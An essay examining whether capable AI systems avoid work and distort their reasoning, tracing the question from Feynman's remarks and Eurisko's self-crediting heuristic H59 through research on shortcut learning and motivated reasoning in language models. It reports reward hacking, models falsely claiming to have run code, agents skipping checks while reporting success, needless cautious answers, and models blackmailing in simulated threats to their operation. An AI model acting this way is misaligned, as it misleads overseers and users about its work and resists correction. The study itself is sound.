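# Do capable AI systems take shortcuts and distort their reasoning as people do, and does it matter for safety?

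## Feynman's claim and the program behind it

In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that computer programs that could learn were starting to find ways to avoid work and to distort their own judgement of what was working, as people do. Researchers now ask whether far more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, do the same. Anyone who relies on such a system needs to know whether it did the whole task and whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. Researchers disagree about how common these failings are, what causes them, and whether they fade as systems improve.

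On 26 September 1985, after Feynman's lecture on how computers work, *Hardware, Software and Heuristics* (1985), a listener asked him whether a machine would ever think like a human being and be more intelligent than one. Feynman said machines would not think like human beings, because engineers get the best they can out of their materials, and those materials are not nerves. He pointed out that aeroplanes do not flap their wings, and that computers do arithmetic faster than people and by other means. Whether machines would be more intelligent, he said, depended on how intelligence was defined. Another listener asked whether computers could discover new ideas by themselves, and Feynman replied with a story about a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had invented some odd rules. Open Culture's *Will Machines Ever Truly Think?* quotes his conclusion from the recording that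 "we are getting close to intelligent machines", but that "they're showing the necessary weaknesses of intelligence".

In the transcript that accompanies WordSpike's *Richard Feynman* (2025), Feynman said that anyone who builds an intelligent machine will get "all kinds of crazy ways of avoiding labor". He also described a second weakness, which he called a psychological distortion, and concluded that such weaknesses are "necessary". He had just denied that machines would think as people do, so he can hardly have meant that they would pick up bad habits by imitation. He seems to have meant that anything intelligent will have these weaknesses, whatever it is made of.

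### How Eurisko scored its own rules

Lenat, who worked at Stanford University, called the program Eurisko and described it in *EURISKO* (1983). It grew out of his earlier program, the Automated Mathematician (AM), which started from 115 ideas in set theory and altered and combined them using several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. AM reached arithmetic and prime numbers, then made few further useful discoveries. The journalist George Johnson reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of good concepts among its discoveries fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which worked poorly for numbers. He therefore stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that the program could alter, test and discard them too.

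Each concept was a record with named slots. One of Lenat's examples is the record for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its Worth slot started at 500 on a scale from 0 to 1000. Simulated battles then showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, and the program lowered the figure to 100. A separate score measured how useful the record had been to Eurisko's own work, including how little computer time it had wasted. A slot called MyCreator named the person who had typed in the record or the heuristic that had generated it. Johnson reports that every MyCreator slot held Lenat's name at the start of the war-game experiments, and that the names of heuristics filled more and more of them as the program ran.

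When several heuristics applied to a task, Eurisko gave priority to the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal. It also learned from bad heuristics. In one run it loosened a much-used heuristic called H12 by changing an AND to an OR in the test that decided when H12 might be relevant. The new version passed that test far more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in that kind of test. It gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed, recorded how well each one worked, and eventually kept two.

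Lenat left Eurisko running overnight on one or more Xerox computers, and the war-game work alone took 1300 hours of processor time. Each morning he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of programs that improve themselves, attributes much of Eurisko's success to this routine. It follows the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who judged in 1987 that Eurisko depended on its user to judge and prune, and had no truly autonomous credit assignment. Eurisko's best-known bug was a failure of credit assignment, which means deciding which parts of a system caused a good result and should be strengthened.

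### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko generated, H59, climbed quickly to a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement and could not at first see what it did that was so valuable. Close monitoring gave the answer:

1. Some other heuristic produced a new conjecture, and the program rated the conjecture highly.
2. H59 then added its own name to the conjecture's discoverers.
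3. The program counted the discovery in H59's favour, and H59's Worth rose.
4. A higher Worth gave H59 preference over rival heuristics, and so more chances to sign their work.

In Johnson's description of the same trick, the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth, inserted its name in their MyCreator slots, and did nothing else useful. He wrote that it had, in effect, learned how to cheat. This required no intention, because Eurisko generated variants of its heuristics and favoured those whose scores rose, so a variant that raised its own score directly did very well. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on AI systems that extend their own concepts, calls such heuristics parasitic because they captured the criterion that scored them.

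Lenat found the general problem hard to fix. Heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This fairly simple barrier was enough for his purposes, which is some evidence against Feynman's word "necessary". But the barrier only removed the opportunity to tamper with that code, and Eurisko went on favouring whatever scored well.

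Feynman had heard Lenat give a talk about the program, and his retelling differs from the written accounts. *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the fullest text of it, a machine-tidied transcript with several garbled sentences, though this part is clear. Feynman calls the rule "heuristic 693" and gives its score as 999 out of a thousand. The rule is an instruction to give heuristic 693 the credit whenever the program assigns credit. The score matches Lenat's, but Lenat's rule was H59, and it worked differently. H59 falsified the record of who had discovered what, which made an unaltered scoring procedure produce the wrong result, whereas Feynman's rule interfered with the scoring procedure itself.

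Lenat's version deserves more trust because he debugged the program and published his account two years before Feynman spoke. Feynman also misremembered other details. He said that Eurisko won its first tournament with one enormous battleship and its second with a hundred thousand little boats, but the real 1981 fleet had 96 ships. These discrepancies don't affect Feynman's main point, because in every account a worthless rule rose to the top of the program's own ranking of what worked.

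### The rule that saved effort

Feynman's evidence that the program avoided labour is much weaker. He said that each new idea was labelled as coming from Lenat or from the machine, and that the program made up a rule to ignore some of these ideas. The rule saved a lot of time. The transcript is unclear where he says which ideas the rule ignored. *ai feyman* (2025), a Japanese summary of the talk, takes them to be the ones labelled as Lenat's.

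Lenat reports something close to the reverse. During what he calls an ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and the problem disappeared when Eurisko chose it as one of the first to eliminate. Lenat mentions no saving of effort. Johnson leaves this bug out. The other bug he describes, a heuristic that keeps triggering itself in an endless loop, wastes time. Lenat may have told his audience about a further bug that he never wrote up, but half of Feynman's claim rests on a story that Lenat did not publish.

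Lenat's paper contains a better example of saved effort, which Feynman did not use. Lenat wrote Eurisko in Lisp, a programming language with two tests of sameness. EQUAL compares the contents of two structures, while EQ only checks whether they are the same object in memory, which is quicker but can give a different answer. Lenat had supplied a general heuristic for replacing a function, wherever possible, with one that could often stand in for it and used fewer resources. Eurisko derived from this the rule of using EQ instead of EQUAL to save time, and applied the rule to its own code. Most of these changes were bugs, but a few were improvements. Later the program defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous.

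This is a real shortcut with a drawback, but explaining it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Lenat had asked for economy both in that heuristic and in the scores, which took account of wasted computer time.

### The same search won a tournament

The war game was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat had never played it when he entered Eurisko's fleet in the 1981 national tournament. He had added 146 concepts from the game to Eurisko by hand and given it a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be the best. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles that took between two and thirty minutes each, and derived new design heuristics from the differences between winners and losers. It ended with 96 ships, most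 of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet lost more ships than it sank in the early exchanges of fire, but it had so many that these losses didn't matter.

Much of the advantage came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew, for example, cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people on them. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to keep the ship fighting.

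The fleet also included one tiny, very agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit, and it decided the final. Eurisko had come upon the design when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its side in a simulation. The rules let players withdraw and repair damaged ships, so a losing player with an unhittable ship could leave it alone in the front line, repair everything else and begin the battle again, as often as necessary. Lenat pointed this out to his last opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered. The organisers banned repairs for the following year, but Eurisko won again in 1982, mostly with fast ships that had no armour.

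Lenat divided the credit for the 1981 win about 60/40 between himself and the program, and added that neither could have won alone. Eurisko produced all the innovative designs, while Lenat caught errors that would have wasted a lot of machine time. He said openly that the designs exploited loopholes and were of little use for learning about real naval warfare. He did not mind, since his aim was to win the tournament.

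The same kind of search produced both H59 and the 101-man crew. In each case the program found an easy way to get a high score that the people who wrote the scoring rules had not foreseen. Lenat counted a trick that brought victories as a success because he wanted victories, but a trick that raised Worth without any usefulness was a bug because he wanted Worth to measure usefulness. The search had access to what he wanted only through the scores.

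### Two failings and four explanations

Feynman combined two failings that need separate evidence, avoiding work and distorting judgement. The first concerns how much work a system does. A *shortcut* is an easier route to a result that skips work the task was meant to require, whether or not the system says so. *Laziness* here means doing less of a task than was asked despite being able to do it, and describes behaviour, not a feeling. The second failing concerns what the system concludes. In *motivated reasoning*, something other than the evidence determines the conclusion, and the argument is then made to fit it. Either failing can occur without the other, since a system can take a shortcut and openly say so, or do a lot of work to support a conclusion it was always going to reach. They can also occur together in *overclaiming*, when a system reports work that its own record shows it did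 not do. People now make this complaint about current AI products.

H59 was *reward hacking*, the modern term for getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. H59 fits neither description well, because it did not skip part of a task and had no argument to distort.

The term belongs to *reinforcement learning* (RL), training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. Today's leading AI systems are language models. They first learn to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people, and then go through RL. The *grader* is the person, program or model that gives the score during training or testing. Eurisko had two graders: its own scoring code, and Lenat, who checked the results in the morning. The code gave H59 a high score, but Lenat caught the problem.

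Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text the *chain of thought*. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file system or a browser. A *monitor* is a model or person that reads an AI system's reasoning or actions to catch misconduct. Lenat did roughly this when he went through the heuristics his program had produced overnight.

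People still dispute Feynman's claim that the weaknesses are necessary, and there are four main positions. Some hold that any learner with limited time and computing power will take shortcuts and distort its beliefs, whatever it is made of. Others think that models copy these failings from the human writing they learn from. A third group blames training, because a grader can reward only the success it can detect, and looking successful is often easier than succeeding. Sceptics say that capable systems outgrow these failings or never had them, and that much of what looks like laziness or self-deception is ordinary error.

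## The case that any limited learner takes shortcuts and bends beliefs

The first of the four positions is that Feynman was right about intelligence in general. Every real thinker has limited time, computing power and data. Its defenders argue that such a thinker must leave some work undone and will learn the easiest rule that fits what it has seen. They also argue, on weaker grounds, that what it wants will affect what it believes. A sound version of the argument would cover people, Eurisko and today's language models.

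### When to stop thinking

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticized economic theory for assuming that people know their options, can rank every outcome and calculate which option is best. Simon, who soon afterwards helped to found AI research, saw no evidence that anyone does this in a choice of any complexity. He proposed studying choices that are sensible given the chooser's actual information and computing capacity, an approach researchers now call *bounded rationality*. It treats limited computing capacity as part of the problem the chooser faces, just as limited running speed is part of the problem an animal faces.

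One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house, who may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this *satisficing*, and it can save a lot of work. He estimated that the next sixteen moves from a middle-game chess position could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 when he looked only for clearly won positions. A player who stops there isn't lazy in the sense used here, because nobody could examine the rest.

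Satisficing leaves open how high to set the bar. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a more general answer in 1991 with the *value of computation*. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it, this is the expected improvement in a decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the computing. When no further computation has a positive value, the thinker should stop and act. For a thinker that looks only one step ahead, the formula is:

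VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b is what the thinker believes now, c is a possible computation, and b′ is what the thinker would believe after doing it. U(a | b) is how good action a looks given beliefs b. Each "max" picks the action that looks best, and E averages over the possible results of the computation. The formula implies that a computation is not worth doing if no result could change what the thinker does.

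Suppose a reviewer, human or machine, can open one more program file for 1 unit of effort. Catching a defect is worth 100 units, and opening the file always reveals a defect if there is one. If the chance of a defect is 2%, the expected gain is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, more than the effort, so the reviewer should open the file. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected gain is only 0.5 units, so the reviewer should skip it. The break-even chance is 1%.

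Small omissions add up. If there are 200 such files, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a defect, a reviewer who follows the rule skips them all, because opening them would take 200 units of effort for an average benefit worth only 100. Yet there is a 63% chance that at least one is defective, so a reviewer who applies the rule perfectly will still miss something more often than not. This is the strongest argument for calling the avoidance of work a necessary weakness.

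The rule doesn't specify whose valuations to use. Suppose the user values a caught defect at 100, but training has left an AI reviewer acting as if it were worth 20. The reviewer's break-even point is then a 5% risk, so it will skip every file with a risk between 1% and 5%. That is optimal by the reviewer's valuation, but the user would want those files opened and would see skipping them as lazy. A user who had asked for every file to be checked could also fairly complain about skipped files with a 0.5% risk, even though checking them isn't worthwhile by the user's own valuation.

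### Habits that stand in for calculation

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), pointed out that finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. They proposed judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program the same machine could run would do better in the same environment. Such a program doesn't have to work out the value of each computation, as long as its usual methods work well overall.

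Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied this idea to people. They define the best mental strategy as the one that maximises the expected value of its result minus the expected value of the resources it uses, including time and attention that other decisions could have used. Evolution, childhood development and learning have already given people simple rules that come close to this optimum, so people don't have to work it out themselves. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second without looking at the other five, because its lowest payoff is $5.50. Training could likewise give an AI system habits of stopping early that the system never has to work out for itself.

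The evidence on people is mixed. In one task, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and they earn more by getting through many judgements correctly. Lieder and Griffiths report that people collect too much information before answering, so limited thinkers can do too much work as well as too little. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal, and they offer their theory mainly as a way of generating models to test. It therefore can't prove that any particular human habit is the best use of a limited brain.

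Several researchers apply the same trade-off to machines. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores people and planning algorithms on one scale, the expected reward from a plan minus a penalty for the computation it takes. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's stopping rule to language models. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) extends the trade-off to agents that operate software through its screens and buttons. It covers reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking whether an action worked, all of which add to the time a task takes. An agent designed on this principle will sometimes leave its own work unchecked, as its designers intended.

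### Learning the easiest cue

A second argument concerns what a system learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected cases in which a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, had learned a rule that worked on familiar examples but failed on slightly different ones. Most of these cases involved networks that classify images. Some networks recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass had been a good enough clue in training. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, and used the pneumonia rate there in its predictions.

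Their own small experiment shows how this happens. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fitted these pictures:

- judge by the shape
- count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller
- judge by the position

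The network learned to judge by position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. The training pictures contained nothing to show that people meant it to judge by shape.

Which rule a network learns depends on which is easiest to learn. Geirhos and colleagues trace this to the network's structure, its training data, the measure of error and the procedure that adjusts the network. The most common measure of error for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. More data rarely removes the problem, because cows do tend to stand on grass and a network can still use the grass to identify them.

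Geirhos and colleagues suggest that all learning systems may tend to take shortcuts. They give the examples of students who memorise answers for a multiple-choice exam and rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour but were smelling the paint. One of the team heard the rat story from another researcher in the early 1990s, so it is more an illustration than evidence. The examples from machine learning are much stronger evidence.

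The X-ray network took a shortcut in the sense used here, since it reached a diagnosis without examining the lungs. It was not being lazy, because training had never given it the ability to examine them properly, whereas the reviewer who skips a file could have opened it. The two kinds of shortcut look alike from outside but need different remedies, since telling the network to try harder would not help.

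### The car wash

Language models have learned from far more varied data than those image classifiers, but they seemed to make the same mistake on a question that spread on social media in February 2026. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated how much such answers depend on the obvious cue of the short distance and how much on the unstated requirement that the car be there.

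They first took seven models whose inner workings are public and measured how strongly each favoured "walk" over "drive" at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that fully accounted for the requirement would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations. Making the destination a car wash only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount at every distance. Six models favoured walking to the car wash at short range and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh answered correctly, but only because it had little preference for walking anywhere.

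This fits the account of the easiest cue quite well. In a broader test of 14 models, accuracy similarly rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the misleading cue went from strong to weak. Models did worst when an object had to be present, like the car at the car wash, averaging 61.5% correct.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removed the hidden requirement and reversed the right answer. They tested ten models on these pairs in July 2026. Every model acted on a requirement that was no longer there more often than it missed a real one. The models acted on an absent requirement in 12% to 39% of trials, against about 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got every question right when the requirement applied, but chose the more cautious option 18% of the time when it didn't. A model that simply followed the obvious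 cue would not make this mistake. The models may have learned a second cue, that the cautious answer is usually the safe one.

Li and colleagues also told four of the models to think step by step, but this did not help either, and the difference between their answers to the two versions hardly changed. If the models had failed only because they were saving effort, the instruction should have helped somewhat, although some of them may already have been reasoning at length by default. The best model in the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, told the two versions apart slightly better than the human raters did. That comparison probably overstates how well people do, because the questions were chosen based on the same raters' agreement.

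### Rewarding what a system believes

Saving effort and following easy cues do not explain why errors would favour conclusions the thinker would like. Limited attention distorts beliefs, but not always towards comfortable ones. Lieder and Griffiths note that people often consider only the best and worst outcomes, which can make them afraid of flying as well as eager to play the lottery. Motivated reasoning needs something that pushes towards a particular conclusion, and reward is one candidate.

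The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. If you go to a place full of lions and one mauls you, it helps if your brain becomes less likely to plan such trips. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant, because it means you have to run away. If the part of your brain that recognises lions learned in the same way, it would learn to stop recognising them, and the next lion would eat you. Alexander concludes that reward improves the parts of the brain that choose behaviour but would damage the parts that work out what is around you, so the latter must learn differently.

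The alternative is to learn from prediction errors. Such a system predicts what it will observe, then adjusts itself to reduce the difference between the prediction and the observation. If it correctly predicts a lion, it has no error to correct, even if the lion is unpleasant. The lion problem arises only when reward, rather than prediction error, trains the belief.

The timing of the reward matters too. Suppose that the penalty is 10 for running away and 1000 for being mauled, and that an unnoticed lion attacks one time in five. The average penalty for failing to notice a lion is 200, so a learner that survived and received both penalties would keep noticing lions. It would learn to ignore them only if the penalty for running away reached the part that recognises lions, and the penalty for being mauled came too late or was assigned to something else. This would be a failure of credit assignment,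 like the one that raised a worthless rule to the top of Eurisko's ranking.

In people the two kinds of learning may mix. Turning your head to see whether a yellowish blob is a lion is a behaviour, but it determines what you come to believe. Alexander compares it with opening a budgeting program when you suspect you are behind on your taxes. Many people put off looking because the bad news comes at once and the penalty comes months later. He suggests that reward might shape a belief by only 5%, which would be too little to convince you that you had paid but enough to teach you not to check. He presents this as speculation about how the brain works and cites no experiments.

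One could extend the argument to any planner that searches for thoughts it rates highly, because not thinking about unpleasant possibilities is an easy way to find such thoughts. But a planner chooses between actions by predicting their results. If it predicted success whatever it did, it couldn't choose between them, so a planner that works at all needs some predictions that don't depend on what it wants.

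### Which parts of a language model's training reward beliefs

The first and longest stage of a language model's training does not meet the condition. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts it according to how much probability it gave to what actually came next, not how pleasant the continuation was. An accurate prediction will reproduce a writer's wishful thinking, but that is copying, which is central to the second of the four positions. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers, where it is also adjusted according to how closely its predictions match a given text.

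RL does meet the condition, because the behaviour it rewards includes the model's written statements about its findings. In Alexander's account, vision is protected because a separate part of the brain handles it, but a language model normally has no such part. RL adjusts the model's weights to produce a better-scoring report, including weights that help the model recognise a bug. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier version, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it.

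Whether training rewards accuracy then depends largely on the grader. If the grader compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, a false belief about the solution usually loses points, so reward roughly tracks accuracy. A grader that judges answers by how good they look can reward inaccurate ones, and the explanation that attributes shortcuts and distorted beliefs to training starts from such cases.

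For an agent, the closest parallel to turning one's head is choosing which files to open and which tests to run. Suppose that in training, attempts where a test failed often ran out of time during long repairs, while attempts that skipped the test and announced success scored well. RL would then favour skipping the test, which would leave the model uninformed even though its ability to judge evidence was intact.

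RL could also change only what a model writes about a problem, while the model still recognizes it. That would be closer to lying than to failing to notice the problem. The mechanism alone doesn't determine which of these happens, so researchers have had to examine the reasoning of models after RL to find out.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a different reason for distorted beliefs. In his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he argued that where animals gain by deceiving one another, natural selection will also make them better at spotting deception. Selection may then favour hiding some facts and motives from the conscious mind, because a liar who knows the truth may give it away, for example by looking nervous. On this theory self-deception is useful because it helps an animal deceive others, whereas in the lion example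 it is a fault in the learning process.

The theory holds only if deception benefits the deceiver, other people can detect it from signs that come from knowing the truth, and believing the falsehood suppresses those signs. The benefit must also outweigh the harm from acting on a false belief, unless another part of the mind retains the truth and can use it when needed.

Limited computing power doesn't imply any of these assumptions about social life. A chess program that never has to convince anyone would gain nothing by deceiving itself. A language model does have an audience, and if a grader penalised signs that the model represented its answer as wrong, training might favour removing those signs. But a written answer has no blush or trembling voice to reveal deception, and a model can learn to leave a fact out of its answer while still representing it. So even if Trivers's theory is right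 about people, it gives little support to the claim that every intelligence must deceive itself.

### How much of this is necessary

Some approximation is unavoidable. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing an action requires computation, which takes time, so no agent can always do what is best in all but trivial environments. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that overcoming shortcut learning entirely may be impossible. But the need for some approximation doesn't make any particular approximation necessary.

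Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, attributes many human habits to three limits: people have one lifetime to learn in, one brain to think with, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain. Machines need not share these limits to the same degree. For instance, people break large problems into smaller goals, which can seem like part of intelligence itself, but a system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end. The fastest human solvers of a Rubik's cube take about 50 moves, whereas a computer with an enormous table of solutions never needs more than 20. On Griffiths's account, we should expect AI systems to resemble people where they work under similar limits. An agent with a fixed amount of time and computing power faces such limits to some extent.

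Changes in design can also remove particular shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues note that another standard type of network, which responds to a shape the same way wherever it appears, could not have relied on position to tell stars from moons. Cheaper computing can also reduce skipped work. If the penalty for opening a file fell from 1 to 0.1, the break-even chance of a defect would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the reviewer would open all 200 files. On harder tasks, the reviewer would still have to leave something out. Some omissions don't save anything worthwhile. Simon warned that the approximations organisms use may not be the best available at their level of computing power.

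The case for self-serving beliefs is weaker still, because it depends on reward training the beliefs. Alexander's own argument contains a counterexample in human vision, since people can see lions. Designers could try to copy this by training the part of a system that judges evidence only on its prediction errors. Doing the same for decisions about where to look would be harder, because those decisions are behaviour and have to serve some goal.

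Limits on computing also don't explain why a system would hide what it skipped. A reviewer that leaves 200 files unopened can say so in one sentence, with almost no extra computation. If it reports a full review instead, something other than the effort of checking must explain the false report. Disclosure also greatly reduces the harm, because it lets the user decide whether to request a fuller check or accept the 63% risk of a defect. A user who believes the false report won't know there is a decision to make.

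## The case that models copy these failings from people

Human writing is full of excuses, flattery and half-finished jobs. Language models learn to predict such writing, and some researchers think the models learn these failings from it. This claim, unlike Feynman's, applies only to systems that learn from people. It also suggests a different remedy, since training a system on better text, or having it imitate better-chosen people, might produce one without the failings.

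### How predicting text could teach bad habits

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe how models could copy these failings from people in *The Persona Selection Model*. They point out that predicting what people will write or do requires some representation of their beliefs and motives. They gave part of a story to a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only learned to predict text. In the story, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model ended the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, a model needs some representation of a selfish motive and of a polite way to hide it.

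Later training adjusts one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it talks to users. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant draws on characters the model has already learned, in which case it may share their faults. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's model o3, which sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and even to have miscopied a number from the screen by hand. A programmer might well write that on a forum, but it is hard to see why training would have rewarded the mention of a laptop. Training could have encouraged the claim to have run the code, though, if a grader preferred answers that sounded as if they had been checked.

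### Blackmail as a kind of bargaining

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, the fullest recent statement of this view, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) open with Feynman's remark about the necessary weaknesses of intelligence. Their argument starts from simulated scenarios in which many leading models resorted to blackmail when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. They argue that the models had learned from text how people treat one another when one side has much more power or information, and they reject the idea that the blackmail was malice or a malfunction.

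By learned structures of human interaction they mean four patterns identified by the anthropologist Alan Fiske:

- communal sharing, in which members of a group treat something as belonging to all of them
- authority ranking, in which subordinates obey and superiors direct and protect them
- equality matching, in which people take turns, share equally or return favours and injuries in kind
- market pricing, in which people deal in prices, wages and other ratios

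Blackmail combines two of these, because the blackmailer imposes terms as an authority does and sets a price for silence as a seller does. Sornette and colleagues place it at the far end of a range of deals that also includes ultimatums and monopolies' take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Treaties, contracts and histories constantly describe such deals, so a model learns to produce them in similar circumstances. RL based on people's ratings makes the cooperative patterns more likely, but on this account it leaves the coercive ones in place. Sornette and colleagues compare this training to human self-control, which often fails under stress.

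They report no experiments, and they discuss coercion and deception rather than laziness. Their reasoning could be extended to a contractor on a fixed fee whose client can't inspect the work, since people in that position sometimes do less than they promised. But they expect the harmful patterns to emerge mainly when the stakes are high or the model has few ways out, whereas users complain about lazy AI in routine work. Human writing also describes plenty of honest contractors. Unless we can use the theory to predict which pattern a situation will bring out, it can explain either outcome after the fact.

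More specific predictions can distinguish copying from other explanations. If models copied a failing from text, it should appear before reinforcement learning. It should change with the character the model is playing, because different people fail in different ways. It should also match the human failing in detail, and be absent in situations where people don't show it.

### Which stage of training the biases come from

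Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) came close to testing the first prediction in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two models with published training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on two collections of example instructions and answers, three times per collection with different random settings. They then scored the trained models on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

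Models had more similar patterns of bias when they shared an original model than when they shared the examples used in later training. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by original model scored 0.104, grouping by examples scored 0.028 and random grouping scored 0.014. Grouping by original model was clearly the best of the three, but even those groups overlapped considerably. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, that outside developers had trained.

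This only partly supports copying. Before the later training, the original models showed almost no bias on the three measures that Itzhak and colleagues report for them. On one of these, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, later training raised OLMo's score from 0.00 to 0.53 and T5's from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues infer that the first stage creates a hidden tendency that later training brings out. The two models also differ in their internal design, so a lasting difference between them need not come from the text. The later training used example answers, not RL, so the experiment can't show how much RL would have changed the biases.

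In a 2026 experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues tested this more directly by changing what the models were trained on. When they increased the share of text describing badly behaved AI systems in the first stage of training, the finished assistants behaved worse, while more descriptions of well-behaved AI made them behave better. So what a model learns to predict can affect how it later acts, although the examples in this experiment were AI systems rather than people.

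### Giving the model an identity

Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether a model judges evidence differently when it plays a different person. They gave eight open and proprietary models eight personas that varied in four political and social attributes. The models then did two tasks from studies of people. They had to tell true news headlines from false ones and work out what a set of numerical results showed.

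Models with a persona were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than models without one. The effect was larger for scientific evidence on gun control. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read that evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. If the 90% compares two success rates, it could mean a rise from 40% to 76%, for example. Typical effects were smaller than these maximums. Dash and colleagues also tried to remove the bias with prompts, which mostly failed.

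This is motivated reasoning, and it varied with the persona, as we would expect if models copy it from people. But the experimenters had asked for the persona, so a model that answered like a gun-rights supporter was partly following instructions. The result shows that models can reproduce partisan errors, but not that an ordinary assistant makes them unprompted.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models without giving them a persona. The original experiments involved 8,558 people. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party's position than those who didn't expect to. The models received the same information and cues.

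Pate and colleagues then compared how people and models ranked the conditions, using a measure that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. No model matched people strongly. Only three models could be scored on all four experiments, because the others declined to answer too often in some conditions. Those three averaged between 0.17 and 0.24. In one experiment, Pate and colleagues also gave some of the models demographic personas, but this didn't produce a match either.

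The two sets of results are compatible. Dash and colleagues measured whether an identity changes a model's answers, while Pate and colleagues measured whether pressure changes them the way it changes people's. A model could copy the conclusions that partisans reach through motivated reasoning without copying the way their opinions shift when party loyalty is at stake.

### Giving the model something to hope for

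Wishful thinking is a simpler case, because it needs only a desire and an uncertain outcome. In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) told four models the probability of an event, such as 50% according to 100 simulations, and then asked each model for its own estimate. The events were drawing a ball from an urn, a hurricane, a football result and a result in quidditch, the sport in Harry Potter. In some versions, the model played a character who wanted or dreaded the outcome.

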